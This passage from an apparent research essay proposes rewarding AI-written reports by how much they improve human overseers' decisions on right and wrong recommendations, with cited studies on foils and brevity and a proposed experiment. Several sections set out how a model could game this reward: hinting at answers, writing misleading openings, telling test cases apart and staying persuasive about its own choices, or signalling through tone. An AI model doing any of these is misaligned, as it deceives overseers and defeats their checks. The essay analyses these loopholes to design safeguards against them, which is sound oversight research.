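The last row shows the reader of report B from the opening example. Her 27.5-point gain comes entirely from treating right and wrong recommendations differently. A report gains nothing by persuading her to accept everything or by scaring her into rejecting recommendations at random. With a plain decision reward and an agent that is right 95% of the time, the report that persuades her to accept everything would score highest.

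Most of this effect comes from the coin toss. As with stand-in readers, subtracting the baseline doesn't change the ranking of reports on the same case, but it helps a developer pick cases where an explanation could be useful. For this reason, Guo and colleagues recommend running a pilot without explanations.

The model could still cheat by writing "Don't accept this" whenever the coin has given it the wrong option. Before the reader sees the report, a developer would need to delete sentences that only judge the recommendation. If the developer instead left those sentences in and subtracted whatever the reader scores from them alone, the model could gain by opening with a misleading judgement and correcting it in the next paragraph.

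### Choosing the foil

The foil should come from what readers would otherwise choose, not from the model's guess, because readers need that comparison. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how well models guess the foil. They recall the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and said that was where the money was. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

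In their experiment, people read 15 short scenes, each followed by a why-question, and picked from three options the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Their picks correlated most strongly with what other people thought could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with how similar the alternative was to the actual event (0.62). This is a reason not to use whichever option the AI ranks second, since the reader may have a different alternative in mind. GPT-5.2 chose people's most common pick in 10 of the 15 scenes and Llama-3.1-70B in 12, while two smaller models did so in 6 and 5, about what guessing would achieve. Records of actual choices, like those in the exercise study, are therefore a safer source of alternatives where they exist.

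Training can also reward a contrastive explanation only if the model produces one. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked language models to choose among candidates described in short profiles. The models explained what was wrong with a rival in only 20.8% of cases without prompting, compared with 72.5% when asked to. The developer should therefore ask for a comparison from the start.

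Those comparisons need checking, because about 32% of the specific complaints were false. For example, a model would say that a film's profile did not name its director when it did. Rastogi also tested whether the true complaints mattered, by adding the missing fact to the rival's profile and asking again. In the main version of the test, models switched to the rival more often after this change than after an irrelevant sentence was added, but two variations did not confirm this. So a report can name a real difference that had little effect on the agent's choice. A false difference is worse for an overseer who has to decide about the suppliers themselves. A simple safeguard would be to check each claim about the foil against the source documents and give no reward to a report that contradicts them.

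### Short reports and unseen questions

Without a length limit, a model could include every fact about both options. A stand-in reader would read them all, but a person with ten minutes would not. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for being brief. In the study, participants saw only the parts of an AI's reasoning that they, or a panel of similar readers, would probably consider relevant. Participants then relied less on wrong predictions, although part of the benefit seemed to come from being able to give their own input.

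Their selection rule would be risky for oversight, because an overseer who has never thought about safety certificates would not mark them as relevant, and the report would omit the expired one. Under the candidate reward, a fact counts if it improves her decision, whether or not she would have asked for it. The length limit only forces the AI to choose which facts to include. A developer might begin with 150 words and test other lengths.

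The gain also has a blind spot. If the report reveals that supplier A's certificate has expired, the overseer correctly rejects A. She may still have no idea whether B's certificate is valid, what B charges or when B can deliver. After her decision, she could therefore answer a few questions about the alternatives. The developer would draw them at random from a larger pool and never show them to the model, so the model couldn't write its report around them. If she answers with probabilities, a proper scoring rule also penalises false confidence. The full reward is then

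gain + λ × (score on the questions after the report − score on them after the verdict alone),

where λ sets how much the questions count. Suppose two reports both have a gain of 27.5 points. Readers of the first answer 55% of the questions correctly, readers of the second answer 75%, and people who saw only the verdict answer 50%. With λ = 0.5, the first report earns 30 points and the second earns 40. No experiment can determine the right λ, because it depends on how much the developer cares about what an overseer can do after she rejects something.

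### What could go wrong

Half the recommendations in training are wrong, and few real agents are that bad. Human readers who spend a week on such cases may learn to distrust everything, and a stand-in reader trained on their decisions would copy them. The model would then learn to write for an unusually suspicious audience. The difference is large. Suppose a report contains a warning sign that should make someone who expects half the recommendations to be wrong 80% sure of an error. If only 5% are wrong, the same sign justifies a suspicion of just 17%. An overseer should therefore know how often the agent errs, and reports should describe the warning sign instead of telling her how worried to be. (If a wrong acceptance costs ten times as much as a wrong rejection, 17% is still enough to reject.)

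A developer could instead show readers a realistic mix of cases and give wrong recommendations more weight in the score. If 95% of recommendations are right, each wrong one would count 19 times as much as a right one. This keeps readers' expectations realistic but takes much more of their time. Collecting 200 decisions on wrong recommendations would require 4,000 decisions in all, or 200 hours at three minutes each.

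The model may also detect which cases are tests, because a recommendation assigned by coin flip will often look unlike anything it would have chosen. It could learn to report frankly on those recommendations and remain persuasive about its own. The reward would then make it better at criticizing other people's proposals without improving its reports on itself. The model would have more trouble recognizing a test that used its own genuine mistakes. On a difficult case, a developer could run the agent 20 times, keep one run that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer, and have the model report on each. This method would miss errors that the agent makes on every run, which are probably the ones that matter most.

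Tone is another loophole. If the model writes confidently about right recommendations and hesitantly about wrong ones, readers can decide correctly without considering the evidence. Deleting explicit judgements won't stop this, but having a second model rewrite every report in the same flat style might. That would also remove some honest doubt, so the developer might prefer to put the agent's confidence in a separate field and test whether it is accurate.

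The hardest problem is that the reward gives no credit for options nobody listed. If the experts considered only suppliers A and B, a report gets no credit for mentioning C or suggesting a month's wait, and the length limit discourages including either. Taking the foil from readers' usual choices makes this worse, because the training then leaves out the options they tend to overlook. The developer could reduce these omissions by asking several experts to propose options independently and by including cases where neither A nor B is acceptable. This would still miss options that none of the experts thought of, and rewarding the model for every new suggestion would encourage padding.

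### An experiment against approval

A fair test would train three copies of one model on the same cases with the same budget for human readers. One copy would learn from approval ratings, another from plain decision accuracy at the agent's normal error rate, and the third from the candidate reward. A fourth copy would receive no further training, only an instruction to compare the recommendation with the most likely alternative, because some of the benefit may come from simply asking for contrast. All four would have the same word limit, so that shorter reports could not account for an advantage of the candidate reward. A fifth group of readers would see only the verdict.

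New people would then judge new cases, half of them with mistakes the agent had made by itself. The main measures would be the shares of right and wrong recommendations they accept. They would also answer the questions about alternatives and rate the reports before learning the answers. Carro and colleagues had about half their judges start with the wrong belief. A similar balance would help here, because a report that only confirms what people already think would then show no advantage.

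Detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 50% to 40% would require nearly 400 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group. If each person judges 20 cases, 10 of them with wrong recommendations, each group needs about 40 people. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so 80 would be safer. At three minutes per case, five groups of 80 would take about 400 hours, less than three times as long as the human evaluation in the study by Wen and colleagues.

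An approval reward could favour contrastive explanations in one setting and discourage them in another. People trusted the dissenting reports least, but in the exercise study they felt more in control with contrastive explanations than with unilateral ones, and no less competent. A sense of connection to the AI, which included trust, correlated with both higher accuracy (0.26) and more overreliance (0.22), as one would expect when following the AI's advice is usually right.

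A large gain on coin-assigned recommendations with none on the agent's own mistakes would be the strongest evidence against the candidate reward, because it would mean that the model had learned to recognise the test. If people caught more errors but did no better on the questions about alternatives, λ would be too low or the questions badly chosen. If the approval-trained reports exposed the agent's own mistakes just as well, developers would have little reason to collect cases with known answers.
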